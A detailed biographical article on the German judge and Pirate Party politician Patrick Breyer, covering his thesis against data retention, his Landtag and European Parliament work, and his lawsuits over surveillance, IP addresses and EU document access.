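# Patrick Breyer: judge, Pirate Party politician and surveillance critic

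## How did Breyer come to politics, and what did he do in the Schleswig-Holstein parliament?

Patrick Breyer (born 29 April 1977 in Frankfurt am Main) is a German jurist, judge and Pirate Party politician. He is known for his long opposition to state surveillance, which he has pursued in a doctoral thesis, in two parliaments and in a series of lawsuits. He sat in the Landtag of Schleswig-Holstein, the state parliament in Kiel, from 2012 to 2017 and in the European Parliament from 2019 to 2024.

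Breyer studied law, and in 2004 he received his doctorate from Goethe University Frankfurt and became a judge in Schleswig-Holstein. German judges usually start soon after their training, without first representing clients for years. Breyer is a lawyer by training but not a practising attorney, and in his own cases he is the person suing. The attorney Meinhard Starostik worked with him on the best known of these, a constitutional complaint asking Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to strike down a data retention law.

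### The thesis on data retention

Data retention laws require telecommunications companies to store records of everyone's communications for possible use by the authorities, even when the people concerned are not suspected of anything. These records, called traffic data, show who communicated with whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Phone companies already keep some of this data for billing, but a retention law makes them keep it for longer than they need it.

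A month of such records can reveal a lot. In Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2014), a study of volunteers' phone records in the United States, one participant had a long early-morning call with her sister and two days later called the local branch of Planned Parenthood, which runs reproductive health clinics, several times. PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think* adds that she repeated the pattern two weeks later, and again a month after the first call. The researchers had no recordings of the calls. Anyone who reads the list will still guess that she was pregnant, though the guess may be wrong. In two other cases, the researchers confirmed their inferences of a heart condition and a rifle purchase.

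When Breyer wrote his thesis, Germany had no data retention law; the federal legislature passed one only at the end of 2007. However, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, had put forward a draft in May 2002 under the heading of investigations into child sexual abuse, and it returned to the idea in December 2003. There was also a draft EU framework decision. Breyer (2005), in *Die systematische Aufzeichnung und Vorhaltung von Telekommunikations-Verkehrsdaten für staatliche Zwecke in Deutschland* ("The systematic recording and retention of telecommunications traffic data for state purposes in Germany"), concludes that general retention breaches both the German constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. He thinks redrafting could not fix this, because the main fault is recording people whom nobody suspects.

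German courts test a law of this kind for proportionality. The law must be capable of serving its purpose, no milder means may serve that purpose equally well, and the loss of freedom must not be out of proportion to the gain. Breyer accepts that data retention meets the first two conditions. Retained data could help in some cases, he writes, and no milder means would work as reliably in all of them. He also rejects two stronger arguments, that retention violates human dignity and that it destroys the core of telecommunications secrecy, since it leaves the content of communications alone. His case therefore rests on the third condition.

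Breyer counts only prevented harm as a benefit. He argues that retribution alone cannot justify intruding on basic rights, and he criticises the Federal Constitutional Court for accepting such intrusions without asking whether prosecution works. Because traffic data describe the past, they mostly help solve past crimes, and he concludes from criminological research that more intensive prosecution does not deter crime. The benefits he still sees are that some offenders go to prison, where they cannot endanger the public, and that some victims get compensation. He also expects experienced criminals to switch to anonymous means of communication.

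He estimates that data retention would help in only a few, mostly minor cases, would not lower the crime rate for long and would do almost nothing against organised crime or terrorism. He concedes that traffic data are often the only way to find the culprit in crimes committed over the networks themselves, and that nobody knew in how many cases retention would make the difference.

The harm falls on everyone who uses a telephone or the internet. Breyer argues that an ordinary connection has only a remote link to crime, citing a calculation by the internet provider T-Online that prosecutors requested 0.0004% of its traffic data, or four records in a million. If the state could record conversations just because people might use them for a crime, he argues, it could just as well build up a system of informers like that of the Stasi, the East German secret police.

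He then disputes the Constitutional Court's view that access to traffic data weighs less heavily than access to content. He argues that a trivial chat with a neighbour reveals less about a person than the complete record of where their mobile phone has been. He adds that computers can sort, link and search traffic data automatically, whereas a recorded telephone call needs a human listener. Breyer expected no computer to be able to analyse speech in the foreseeable future, but software now routinely transcribes and searches it. Content is therefore more exposed than he thought, though this doesn't make traffic data any more harmless.

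Another harm is false suspicion. The police can use traffic data to list everyone who called a victim in a certain period, and the people on the list then have to clear themselves. Breyer reports the case of a Nigerian man in Austria who spent several months in custody because his many telephone contacts made him look like the head of a drug gang. He turned out to be a sought-after adviser in Vienna's Black community. Swedish police arrested innocent people after others had misused their internet access codes.

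These cases are stronger evidence than the statistics around them. Breyer notes that in 1998 the police in western Germany considered 2,728 people guilty of intentional killings or attempts, while the courts convicted only 875. He takes the gap as a sign of how common mistakes are. Some of those suspects will have been convicted of a lesser offence or in a later year, so the gap must overstate the number of errors.

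He also feared that intelligence services might misuse the data for political control, and that outsiders might use it for blackmail or industrial espionage. He expected people who feared their contacts could be used against them to censor themselves to avoid attention, and he thought this would hit organisations critical of the state hardest.

Breyer weighs a small benefit against damage to democracy that he calls immeasurably great, yet he also writes that the evidence of the time did not allow a certain judgment on either. His conclusion therefore depends on his rule about who has to bear the uncertainty. The legislature must establish the facts before a grave intrusion that cannot be undone. He proposed doing this by comparing crime and investigations in EU states that had introduced retention with the years before, and with states that had none. Someone who puts security first could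 reverse the rule and let the state act until the measure proves useless. The figures in the thesis would not be enough to refute that position, but the argument about suspicion would still stand because it does not depend on figures.

Breyer was willing to give the police some access to traffic data. He considered it constitutional for the authorities to order the recording of internet traffic data in individual cases, if the law set high thresholds and the state essentially reimbursed the companies' costs.

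### From the bench to the Pirate Party

Opponents of data retention soon formed the Working Group on Data Retention (Arbeitskreis Vorratsdatenspeicherung), and Breyer became an active member. He helped organise its collective constitutional complaint, spoke at the "Freedom not Fear" (*Freiheit statt Angst*) protest marches, submitted expert statements to parliamentary hearings on subjects such as police law, and ran a blog on data storage.

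The Pirate Party Germany was founded in Berlin on 10 September 2006, modelled on a Swedish party of the same name. On his website's *About me / contact* page, Breyer writes that he became a founding member when he heard of the plan, above all because of the party's commitment to privacy and data protection. The party's first programme opposed excessive state surveillance and called the surveillance of unsuspected citizens a "fundamentally unacceptable violation" of privacy. Breyer wrote this account years later, as a politician, but it closely fits his doctoral thesis. On the same page, he also calls for an independent evaluation of existing surveillance laws, a demand he had already derived from the constitution as a doctoral student.

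### Five years in the Landtag

Breyer's chance to enter parliament came in 2012. The state constitutional court had found parts of Schleswig-Holstein's electoral law unconstitutional and ordered a new election by the end of September that year. According to *Die schleswig-holsteinische Landtagswahl vom 6. Mai 2012* (Horst, 2012), the Pirates had polled steadily above the 5% threshold in the state since entering the Berlin parliament in September 2011, and they briefly reached double figures after a success in the Saarland in March 2012. On 6 May 2012 they won 8.2%. The Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the SSW, the party of the Danish minority, formed the government, and the Pirates went into opposition.

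Torge Schmidt had been the party's leading candidate, but on 21 May 2012 the new parliamentary group chose Breyer as its leader. He held the post until 21 May 2013 and again from 12 April 2016 until the end of the term. Between November 2012 and April 2017 he paid 75,159.18 euros of his parliamentary allowances back to the state to reduce new borrowing. He argued that only 1% of taxpayers had an income like a group leader's, and that the post should not create first- and second-class members.

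By the end of 2015 Breyer had 356 initiatives to his name, according to the newspaper *Die Welt*, which took the figure from the Landtag's information system and called him by far the hardest-working member. The number reflects diligence more than influence, because a written question obliges the government to answer but changes no law, and an opposition bill needs votes from the majority to pass.

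His work on "danger zones" shows how he used both instruments. Since 2007, state law had allowed the police to stop people in a designated area and carry out visual checks without suspecting them of anything. In his 2014 question *Schleierfahndung und Gefahrengebiete in Schleswig-Holstein*, Breyer asked where such zones had existed since 2010 and what they had achieved. The interior minister's list included the whole city of Neumünster, which had been a danger zone since 20 August 2009 because of biker crime, except for about three weeks in June 2012. Burglary was the reason for zones in other districts. In Lübeck, the police had set up one zone for a football match and another for a demonstration.

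The government kept no statistics on crimes that the checks had uncovered or solved, and could not say which crimes they had prevented. It inferred a preventive effect from falling crime figures in Schleswig-Holstein compared with other states, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the zones from other causes. Every zone and extension that police officers had suggested had gone ahead. The minister objected to announcing the zones in public, since this could harm police tactics and push crime elsewhere. The checks intruded on people who were not under suspicion, and the government had not measured their benefit, a problem that must have been familiar to Breyer from his 2005 thesis.

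The Pirate group responded with a bill to abolish the checks, which the Landtag first debated on 19 June 2014. The data protection commissioner of neighbouring Hamburg submitted a statement on the bill and attached a legal opinion on a danger zone in that city's Altona district that January.

Other questions brought out facts that the government had not volunteered, though the answers did not commit it to act on them. In reply to Breyer's *Datenmissbrauch durch Polizeibeamte und andere Landesbedienstete seit 2012* (2015), the interior minister reported that the state's highest authorities had received 37 cases of suspected misuse of personal data since 2012. A few days earlier, the same ministry had answered *Einsätze von Polizeieinheiten in der falschen Wohnung* (2015), stating that police units entered four homes by mistake in 2014, partly because of missing or wrong nameplates and mistaken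 tips from witnesses.

### The police documents of 2014

The danger zones also led to the most embarrassing episode of his time in Kiel. *Übermittlung von Unterlagen des Innenministeriums an Landtagsabgeordnete* (2014), the interior minister's answer to a question from Petra Nicolaisen of the conservative CDU, sets out the sequence of events. On 9 June 2014 Breyer emailed the ministry to ask for the reasons on file for each zone. Staff blacked out personal details by hand and scanned the papers, but the scanning made the blacked-out passages legible again. Nobody in the ministry noticed before it sent the documents to Breyer on 18 June.

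The next day, right after the debate on the bill, the Pirate group put out a press release with a link to the documents. This made public more than 100 pages containing names, official telephone numbers and email addresses of police officers, some of whom were investigating criminal biker gangs. Some of the papers were also marked "for official use only", the lowest German secrecy level. After protests from parliament and the police, Breyer blacked out the personal details and took the classified papers offline.

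Politicians from several parties criticised him, and the police union Gewerkschaft der Polizei filed a criminal complaint. Breyer publicly apologised for not checking the documents carefully enough before publishing them. The public prosecutor did not open an investigation because there were not enough signs of a crime.

Thilo Weichert, then the state's data protection commissioner, criticized both sides. The ministry had not redacted the papers effectively or completely, and should have told Breyer expressly that it was sending him confidential material. Weichert thought it doubtful at best that the papers deserved their secrecy marking. But he said that members of parliament also had to consider confidentiality when using their rights. Weichert was not a natural opponent of Breyer, who had cited him repeatedly in his thesis. The ministry made the first mistake, but Breyer himself chose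 to publish the papers without reading them closely. This exposed the personal data of people who had no say, the kind of harm he had been warning about for ten years.

### Police affairs, a call to order and defeat

In May 2016, during his last year in the Landtag, Breyer publicized accusations that male cadets at the police academy in Eutin had behaved in a sexist and racist way towards female classmates, and that the interior ministry had known and done nothing. The police later refused to take one of the cadets into service. The academy also got a new head, which officials described as a routine rotation.

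The second affair, in May 2017, involved more senior officials. Criminal investigators alleged that colleagues had suppressed exculpatory statements in proceedings against bikers, and that critics inside the force had been bullied. The head of the ministry's police department and the heads of the state police office and the state criminal investigation office lost their posts, and a parliamentary committee of inquiry took up the case.

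In speeches in December 2016 and February 2017, Breyer complained that the other parties had divided the top posts at the state audit office and the state constitutional court among themselves according to party strength, without advertising them. The president of the Landtag called him to order and told him to withdraw his remarks. Breyer had also received a formal reprimand a year earlier, after presenting the governing coalition with an "ostrich prize" for delaying reforms. He challenged the call to order in the state constitutional court, which ruled on 17 May 2017 that the call had violated his constitutional rights as a member of parliament.

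The victory came too late for Breyer to use it in parliament. He had led the Pirates' list in the election of 7 May 2017, in which the party won 1.2% of the vote, seven percentage points less than five years before, and no seats. Some accounts give the last day of his mandate as 6 May 2017, while Breyer gives 6 June. The later date is more likely, because the court's announcement of 17 May still described him as chairman of the Pirate group.

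## What did his lawsuits win, and what did they lose?

Strategic litigation means going to court to change a rule for everyone. Even so, anyone who brings a constitutional complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court must show that the law affects them personally, directly and at present. Cases about mass surveillance suit this requirement because a law that covers every telephone user gives each of them grounds for complaint. The risk is that a court may strike down a law for reasons that leave parliament free to pass a similar one, which has happened to Breyer more than once.

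### The two data retention laws

Germany's first data retention law, which implemented a 2006 EU directive, required telephone and internet companies to store traffic data for six months. It took effect on 1 January 2008. The day before, the Working Group on Data Retention filed a constitutional complaint for 35,000 people, according to *German Federal Constitutional Court rejects data retention law* (2010), a report by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The Working Group's press release, reprinted in Veni's *German Constitutional Court Decided on Data Retention in Germany*, gives the number as more than 34,000. One of the complainants, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, had become federal justice minister by the time the court ruled.

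Breyer, one of the organisers, also spoke for the group in public. The news site Heise reported that he sharply criticised Social Democrats in the Bundestag who had pointed to the coming lawsuits and voted for the law despite their misgivings. He is probably also the "Dr. B…" whom the Federal Constitutional Court's *Data retention unconstitutional in its present form* (2010) lists among the eight lead complainants Starostik represented.

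On 2 March 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void. It described the harm in terms similar to those in Breyer's thesis. According to its press release, *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (2010), retained data can reveal people's political affiliations and weaknesses, and may allow the state to build movement profiles of almost all citizens. The data can also draw people into investigations they did nothing to cause.

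However, all eight judges held that data retention can be compatible with the constitution, which Breyer had denied. It mattered to them that many separate companies would hold the data, so the state would not have it all in one place. They also accepted that tracing past communications is very important to the police. They objected to the way parliament had written the law, which left data security largely to companies under cost pressure and let prosecutors use the data for any offence committed by telephone or internet, however minor.

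The judgment therefore contains something like instructions for a lawful version:

- The law must set a particularly high standard of data security.
- Prosecutors may use the data only where specific facts point to a serious crime, and parliament must list those crimes in advance.
- The police may use it only against a specific danger, for example to someone's life or freedom.
- A judge must normally approve each request, and the people targeted must normally learn of it, at least afterwards.
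- Some contacts, such as calls to anonymous crisis helplines, must stay off limits.

The court set a much lower bar for identifying who was behind an IP address that the police already had. Investigators would need only a sufficient suspicion or a specific danger. They would not need a judge's approval, and requests would not have to be limited to a list of serious crimes. The court reasoned that such a request reveals the name behind one connection and does not give the police the stored data itself.

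Seven of the eight judges found the law unconstitutional, but the court split four to four on what should happen to it. Justice Wilhelm Schluckebier, who dissented, wanted to give parliament a deadline and keep the rules in force until then, within the limits of the court's earlier injunctions. Because of the tie, the normal legal consequence applied and the law was void at once, so the companies had to delete the data they had stored. One more vote for a transition period would have let retention continue for a while under the unconstitutional law, as later happened with subscriber data.

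Breyer's side could use another passage of the judgment in its next case. The court said that data retention must remain an exception and that, once it exists, the state has less room to collect other kinds of data without suspicion. Critics derived from this the idea of an *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, a total account of surveillance, in which a court weighs a new measure together with all those already in force.

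The Bundestag passed a second retention law in October 2015, with shorter periods of ten weeks for traffic data and four weeks for location data. In *Verfassungsbeschwerde*, Starostik (2016) challenged it on behalf of 32,043 people. Breyer was the first of 23 formal complainants, who also included the writers Juli Zeh and Marc-Uwe Kling, a doctor, a priest and the German Journalists' Association. Breyer argued that as a member of the Landtag he received tips about misconduct in the state administration, and that his traffic data would reveal who sent them. The complaint included the total account, with sections on mobile phone mast queries, financial data and cameras. In a supplementary brief published by Digitalcourage (2016), Starostik added the EU's new rules on storing air passengers' data.

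The Constitutional Court never ruled on the merits of Breyer's complaint. In a separate case brought by telecommunications companies, the Federal Administrative Court had asked the EU's Court of Justice about the same law. On 20 September 2022, the EU court ruled that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data for fighting serious crime. The Constitutional Court rejected Breyer's complaint as inadmissible on 14 February 2023. *Lawsuits against Data Retention Dismissed* (ulif, 2023) reports that the main reason was that the complainants had not explained why they still needed a ruling.

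The Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) set out its reasoning the next day in a parallel case, *Erfolglose Rechtssatzverfassungsbeschwerde gegen die anlasslose Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (2023). A law that breaches EU law does not apply in Germany, so there is normally no need to test it against the German constitution. Complainants must also update their case when the law changes, and these complainants had not done so after the Luxembourg judgment.

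This formal defeat was avoidable. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Anordnung der Auslagenerstattung im Verfassungsbeschwerdeverfahren nach Erledigterklärung* (2023) records that another group of complainants declared their case settled in May 2023, and that the court then ordered the state to reimburse their expenses. Breyer still got most of what he wanted in August 2023, when the Federal Administrative Court held that the retention duty was wholly incompatible with EU law and inapplicable. But he can claim only part of the credit. His complaint had asked the Constitutional Court to refer the question to Luxembourg, but the question got there through the companies' case.

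The Luxembourg judgment also has exceptions. States may order general retention for a limited set of reasons when they face a serious threat to national security. To fight serious crime, they may order targeted retention, have companies quickly freeze existing data, or require them to store everyone's IP addresses. Current German plans build on the exception for IP addresses.

### Subscriber data and anonymous SIM cards

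Breyer's longest series of cases concerned subscriber data. The first, from 2005, challenged the provisions of the Telecommunications Act that made companies collect such data and hand it to the authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 January 2012* (2012) upheld the automated procedure, in which authorities query customer records electronically, and left the manual procedure, in which an authority writes to the company, largely intact.

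Breyer won on two points. The authorities could no longer use the manual procedure to find out who had been using a changing IP address, because this affects the secrecy of telecommunications and not just a customer file. They could demand access codes, such as passwords, only if they met the legal conditions for using them. Parliament had until 30 June 2013 to replace the rule on access codes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

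Parliament passed new rules in the spring of 2013, before the deadline. Breyer and Katharina Nocun, a former managing director of the Pirate Party, challenged them that year together with 6,373 others, according to the Humanistische Union's *Karlsruhe* (2020). In July 2020 the court published its order of 27 May, which found the central provision unconstitutional, along with several federal laws covering customs investigators and all three federal intelligence services.

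Again the court allowed the authorities to obtain subscriber data in principle, but it required a proportionate legal basis both for the company handing over the data and for the authority retrieving it (Law Society of Ireland, *German court strikes down telecoms data laws*, 2020). It had already demanded separate rules for the two steps in 2012. This time it let the old provisions continue, with restrictions, until the end of 2021 at the latest. People whose data the authorities requested between 2013 and 2020 benefited little from the victory.

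The 2012 order had also left in place the duty to register prepaid SIM cards. Anyone who buys one in Germany must give the company their name, address and date of birth, although the company does not need them for billing. Patrick and Jonas Breyer took this part of the case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Requirement to collect data to identify users of pre-paid SIM cards* (2020), the judges found by six votes to one that registration did not violate the right to private life. They considered the interference limited because the companies store only a few details and no record of calls. They also relied on the safeguards around requests from the authorities, including possible review by an independent data protection body. The court accepted that registration makes investigations simpler and faster. Inimõigustegiid's *Breyer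 vs. Saksamaa* notes that the court saw no European consensus on the question and so left states some discretion. EDRi's *ECtHR* (2020) counts 15 Council of Europe states with compulsory registration and 32 without, which could equally support the argument that most states manage without it.

The dissenting judge, Carlo Ranzoni, thought the interference was more serious than the majority did and the safeguards weaker. Four months later, the German Constitutional Court gave some support to his view of the safeguards when it found the rules on manual requests unconstitutional. The Strasbourg court was judging mainly the storage of the data and the German court the access to it, so the rulings did not directly conflict. But the Strasbourg court had accepted the storage partly because access was limited.

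Breyer called the judgment "a black day for whistleblowers and press informants" in *No right to anonymous communications*. It became final in September 2020, and Germans still cannot lawfully buy an unregistered SIM card from a German provider.

He had more success against automatic number plate scanning by the police. The Humanistische Union, a civil rights association that took part in the litigation, credits him with a win in 2018.

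### When is an IP address personal data?

The case that made Breyer's name familiar to data protection lawyers began in 2008. Most websites of German federal institutions logged the page, any search terms, the time, the amount of data and the visitor's IP address for every visit. The government said it needed the logs to fend off attacks and prosecute attackers. Breyer wanted the courts to forbid it from keeping his IP address after he had left a site, except when needed to restore the site after a fault.

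An IP address is a number that a server uses to send a page to the visitor who requested it. Many home connections have a dynamic address, which changes each time the connection is renewed. The website operator sees the address and the time but no name. The visitor's internet provider knows which customer had that address at that time, so the two sets of records together identify the customer. Data protection law covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The dispute was about whether a dynamic address is personal data for a website operator who does not have the provider's records.

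The appeal court in Berlin said it was, but only if the visitor had revealed who they were during the visit, for instance by entering an email address containing their name. Both sides appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. It found legal scholars divided between an "objective" view, under which data is personal for everyone as soon as anyone can identify the person, and a "relative" view, under which it depends on what the particular holder can find out with reasonable effort. In October 2014 the court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

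In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union started from the EU's 1995 data protection directive, under which a person could be identifiable "directly or indirectly". The directive also required courts to consider all means that the operator or anyone else was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. The court concluded that data can be personal even if no single party holds all the information needed to identify someone. But data is not personal if the law prohibits identification, or if identification would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of it is insignificant.

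German law did not allow an internet provider to give a customer's name directly to a website operator. But after a cyberattack, the operator could ask the competent authority for help, and the authority could obtain the name from the provider and start criminal proceedings. The judges regarded this route as a legal means of identifying the visitor, and left the German court to check that it existed. The address was therefore personal data when the federal government held it, even if the visitor had not typed in any information.

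This is closer to the relative view than newspaper headlines suggested. The Irish Times' *European Court of Justice rules IP addresses are personal data* is more accurate in its text, which says that dynamic addresses "may be" personal data in certain circumstances. A website operator without such a legal route could hold the same number without holding personal data. In practice, though, an operator will find it hard to argue that it has no such route if it is in a country where victims of an attack can go to the police.

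Breyer did less well on the second question. The German Telemedia Act allowed website operators to use personal data without consent only to provide the service and charge for it. Most legal scholars read this as requiring operators to delete the data at the end of the visit. The directive also allowed operators to process data for a legitimate interest, unless the visitor's rights outweighed it. The Luxembourg judges held that a member state may not decide the outcome of this weighing in advance for a whole category of data, and that the federal institutions may have a legitimate interest in keeping their websites running.

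So the address fell under data protection law, but the strict German rule that would have required its deletion no longer applied. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), puts the operators' legitimate interest in the headline and the definition of personal data below it.

On 16 May 2017 the Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling. It set aside the Berlin judgment and sent the case back, because the Berlin court had not established whether storing the addresses was necessary to protect these websites. The Berlin court then had to weigh the threat of attacks against the visitors' rights. After nine years, Breyer had helped define personal data for the whole EU, but he still had not won the ban he sought.

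The definition of personal data mattered again in *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for every recipient, since some recipients cannot reasonably find out who is behind the codes. The Board itself could, and it had to tell people at the time of collection who might receive their data. The reasoning was the same as in Breyer's 2016 case, which had brought an operator within the law because someone else could supply the missing name, but this time it left some recipients outside the law.

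In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this into the General Data Protection Regulation, which had replaced the 1995 directive. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The effect would depend largely on what counts as the company's own means. In Breyer's case, identification depended on a public authority and an internet provider. If companies could disregard such indirect means, many website logs and advertising identifiers might fall outside the law. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change before it can take effect.

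### Access to EU documents

Breyer has also sued for access to documents held by EU institutions. The EU's access regulation of 2001 gives citizens a right to such documents, subject to exceptions. He asked the Commission for the written submissions Austria had made when the Commission took it to court for failing to implement the data retention directive. The Commission refused, arguing that the regulation did not cover court submissions at all. Breyer won in the EU's General Court in 2015, and the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal in July 2017. A member state's court submissions now fall under the access rules if the Commission holds a copy, although an exception may still protect them, especially while a case is pending.

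Although Breyer won, the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half of his costs, because he had put written submissions from the case online. The Court considered this an improper use of court papers. Publishing documents by oversight had already got him into trouble in Kiel, but this time he did it deliberately.

His next transparency case concerned iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on border checks. It included an automated lie detector that used software to look for signs of deception in travellers' faces as they answered questions on camera. Breyer asked the European Research Executive Agency, which managed the funding, for the project's documents, including those on its ethical and legal assessment. The agency withheld many of them to protect the commercial interests of the companies and institutes involved. The regulation requires disclosure despite such interests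 if there is an overriding public interest in it, and De Bandt's *Breyer Case* identifies this as a central issue in the appeal.

Breyer sued in 2019, and in December 2021 the General Court partly annulled the agency's refusal. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* welcomed the ruling and quoted the migration lawyer Petra Molnar, who called for stricter rules on such experiments. But the court did not accept that the public interest in the remaining material outweighed the commercial interests. The Court of Justice dismissed Breyer's appeal on 7 September 2023. It corrected part of the lower court's reasoning on fundamental rights, but he got no more documents.

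On the day he lost the appeal, Breyer put out a press release titled *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. The title refers to the first-instance ruling, after which the agency had released many documents, some with passages blacked out. Breyer published these on his website the same day.

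## What did he do in the European Parliament?

Breyer headed the German Pirates' list in the European election of May 2019. The party won 0.7% of the national vote, which was enough for one seat because Germany had no threshold for European elections. Breyer held the seat from 2 July 2019 to 16 July 2024 and was the only German Pirate in the Parliament. He and three Czech Pirates sat with Greens/EFA, a group of Greens, regionalists and Pirates. He was a full member of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) and a substitute on the Legal Affairs Committee.

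Breyer was one of four Pirates among some 700 members, too few to decide a vote, so his best chance of shaping laws was as a shadow rapporteur. For each bill, one member becomes rapporteur, drafts Parliament's changes and leads the negotiations. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who propose wording and trade concessions until a majority supports the text. A shadow rapporteur from a small group can get an idea into the text if larger groups agree with it or need the small group's votes. But shadow rapporteurs do not control the draft, and even a united Parliament cannot pass a law without the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

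Breyer lists seven files that he helped negotiate, including the Digital Services Act and laws on terrorist content online, political advertising and health data. He also writes that the VoteWatch Influence Index ranked him as the "socially" most influential member working on digital policy. Most of his public campaigning was about chat control, the critics' name for EU rules on scanning private messages for child sexual abuse material.

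### From permission to duty

Some webmail and messaging companies, mainly large American ones, already scanned messages voluntarily. This became a legal problem on 21 December 2020, when a new definition brought their services under the EU's 2002 ePrivacy directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2021), known as "chat control 1.0", temporarily suspended two articles of the directive for companies that wanted to keep scanning. It allowed scanning but did not require it.

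The permission did not cover audio. Software could search text for patterns pointing to abuse, but it had to be unable to work out what a conversation was about. Companies had to have an employee check any newly discovered image or suspected approach to a child before reporting it, and they had to publish their error rates. The lawmakers also conceded in the preamble that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. The law was due to expire on 3 August 2024, by which time they hoped to have a permanent one.

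The Commission proposed the permanent law, "chat control 2.0", in May 2022. It would let authorities issue a detection order requiring a service with a significant risk of abuse to search its users' messages, including those of users nobody suspected.

### How scanning works

Software can find known images of child abuse fairly reliably. Organisations that fight child abuse keep databases of digital signatures, called hashes, made from pictures that people have verified as abuse. When a user sends a picture, the messaging company's software computes its hash and looks for a match. Nobody can turn a hash back into the picture. Meta used this method on Facebook Messenger and passed the matches to NCMEC, the American organisation that collects such reports.

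A new image has no entry in the database, so the company needs a classifier, a program trained on examples that estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse. The program may have to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, or abuse from a family's beach holiday photo of a naked child. The company also has to choose how high the estimate must be before the program flags a picture. A lower threshold finds more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures.

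Detecting grooming, an adult's attempt to win a child's trust for sexual purposes, is even harder. The software looks for signs such as a large age difference and wording typical of grooming. It has no verified original to compare a conversation with, and the same sentence can be harmless or alarming depending on whether it comes from an aunt or a stranger.

None of this works on the company's servers if the messages have end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read them. The software would have to check each message on the user's phone before the phone encrypts it, which engineers call client-side scanning.

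### The arguments for and against

Breyer's first objection is that the scanners make too many mistakes. In *Meta/Facebook defends error-prone chat control CSAM scanner algorithms in court*, he reports that Facebook took action against 340,000 EU accounts within two months. About 4,900 users complained, and Facebook upheld 207 complaints. These figures support his objection less than he suggests, because 207 is about 4% of the complaints and 0.06% of the accounts. Many people would be too ashamed or confused to complain, so the real number of errors may be much higher, but these figures can't show whether it is.

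His objection is stronger against classifiers. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day and a program wrongly flags one innocent picture in a thousand. It would flag about a million innocent pictures every day, and someone would have to look at them. Few of the pictures people send are abuse images, so even an accurate program could produce more false alarms than real finds.

Breyer also cites the Swiss federal police, according to whom 80% of the reports from NCMEC were irrelevant under criminal law. This figure measures wasted police work, not the software's error rate, because a scanner can correctly find a picture that turns out to be legal in Switzerland. In *Pirate lawsuit*, he adds that almost 40% of suspects in "child pornography" cases were minors, according to the German police statistics for 2023, published in April 2024. Breyer concludes that scanning mainly criminalises young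 people for careless messages and consensual sexting. But the statistics cover all such cases, however the police learned of them, and some of the minors may have shared images of serious abuse.

The second objection is that client-side scanning, which reads messages before they are encrypted, would put software on everyone's phone that criminals or governments could try to misuse. In February 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian requirement that the messaging service Telegram help the authorities decrypt messages. The court pointed to methods aimed at a suspect's own device. Breyer said the judgment made client-side scanning "clearly illegal". The judgment supports his view that weakening everyone's security to reach a few suspects is disproportionate. But scanning a message before encryption differs from decrypting it afterwards, so the judgment does not settle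 the question as plainly as he claimed.

His third objection, which goes back to his thesis, is that scanning treats everyone as a possible offender, as if the post office opened every letter. Scanning also covers the content of messages, which data retention did not.

He also doubts that suspicionless scanning would catch the worst offenders, who he says use their own forums. In *Destruction of digital privacy of correspondence*, he cites support from the German Child Protection Association, which called such scanning disproportionate and ineffective. The association argued that people share most of this material on platforms and forums, and it wanted more staff and better equipment for the police.

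Most of the child-protection groups that spoke up in Brussels disagreed. In *Dismay as European Parliament votes to limit scope of child sexual abuse regulation* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to get abuse images taken off the internet, and more than 65 child rights organisations objected to ending voluntary detection and to leaving out grooming. ECPAT (2023), an international network against child sexual exploitation, published an appeal to EU leaders in which a coalition of over 80 survivors and organisations rejected any "step back" from existing protection.

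Breyer wants the police to have a suspect before anyone reads private messages, but his opponents' best argument is that a scan may be what first leads the police to a suspect. Grooming can also happen faster than a court can act. Gwyn Jones (2023), in *MEPs call for crackdown on child sexual abuse without ‘mass surveillance’*, cites a report by the WeProtect Global Alliance on social gaming platforms, where conversations can turn into high-risk grooming situations within 19 seconds and take 45 minutes on average. The problem is also large. The European Parliament's *How the EU is fighting child sexual abuse online* gives a figure of more than 36.2 million reports of suspected online abuse in 2023, though one picture can generate many reports.

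Breyer's alternative was to make apps safer from the start, search the public internet for known images and remove them. Safer settings can stop strangers from contacting children, and removal keeps victims' pictures from circulating for years. Neither would do much about abuse images that two unsuspected adults exchange in a private chat. Breyer accepts this gap in order to keep communication confidential, while groups such as ECPAT do not. They would still disagree about this even if better software reduced the false alarms.

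### Parliament's position of November 2023

Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish conservative, was the rapporteur for the permanent law. Breyer negotiated for Greens/EFA (Agence Europe, *European Parliament’s rapporteurs on regulation concerning child sexual abuse material online*). The negotiators agreed on a text on 24 October 2023, and LIBE adopted it on 14 November by 51 votes to 2, with one abstention. It became Parliament's official mandate on 22 November.

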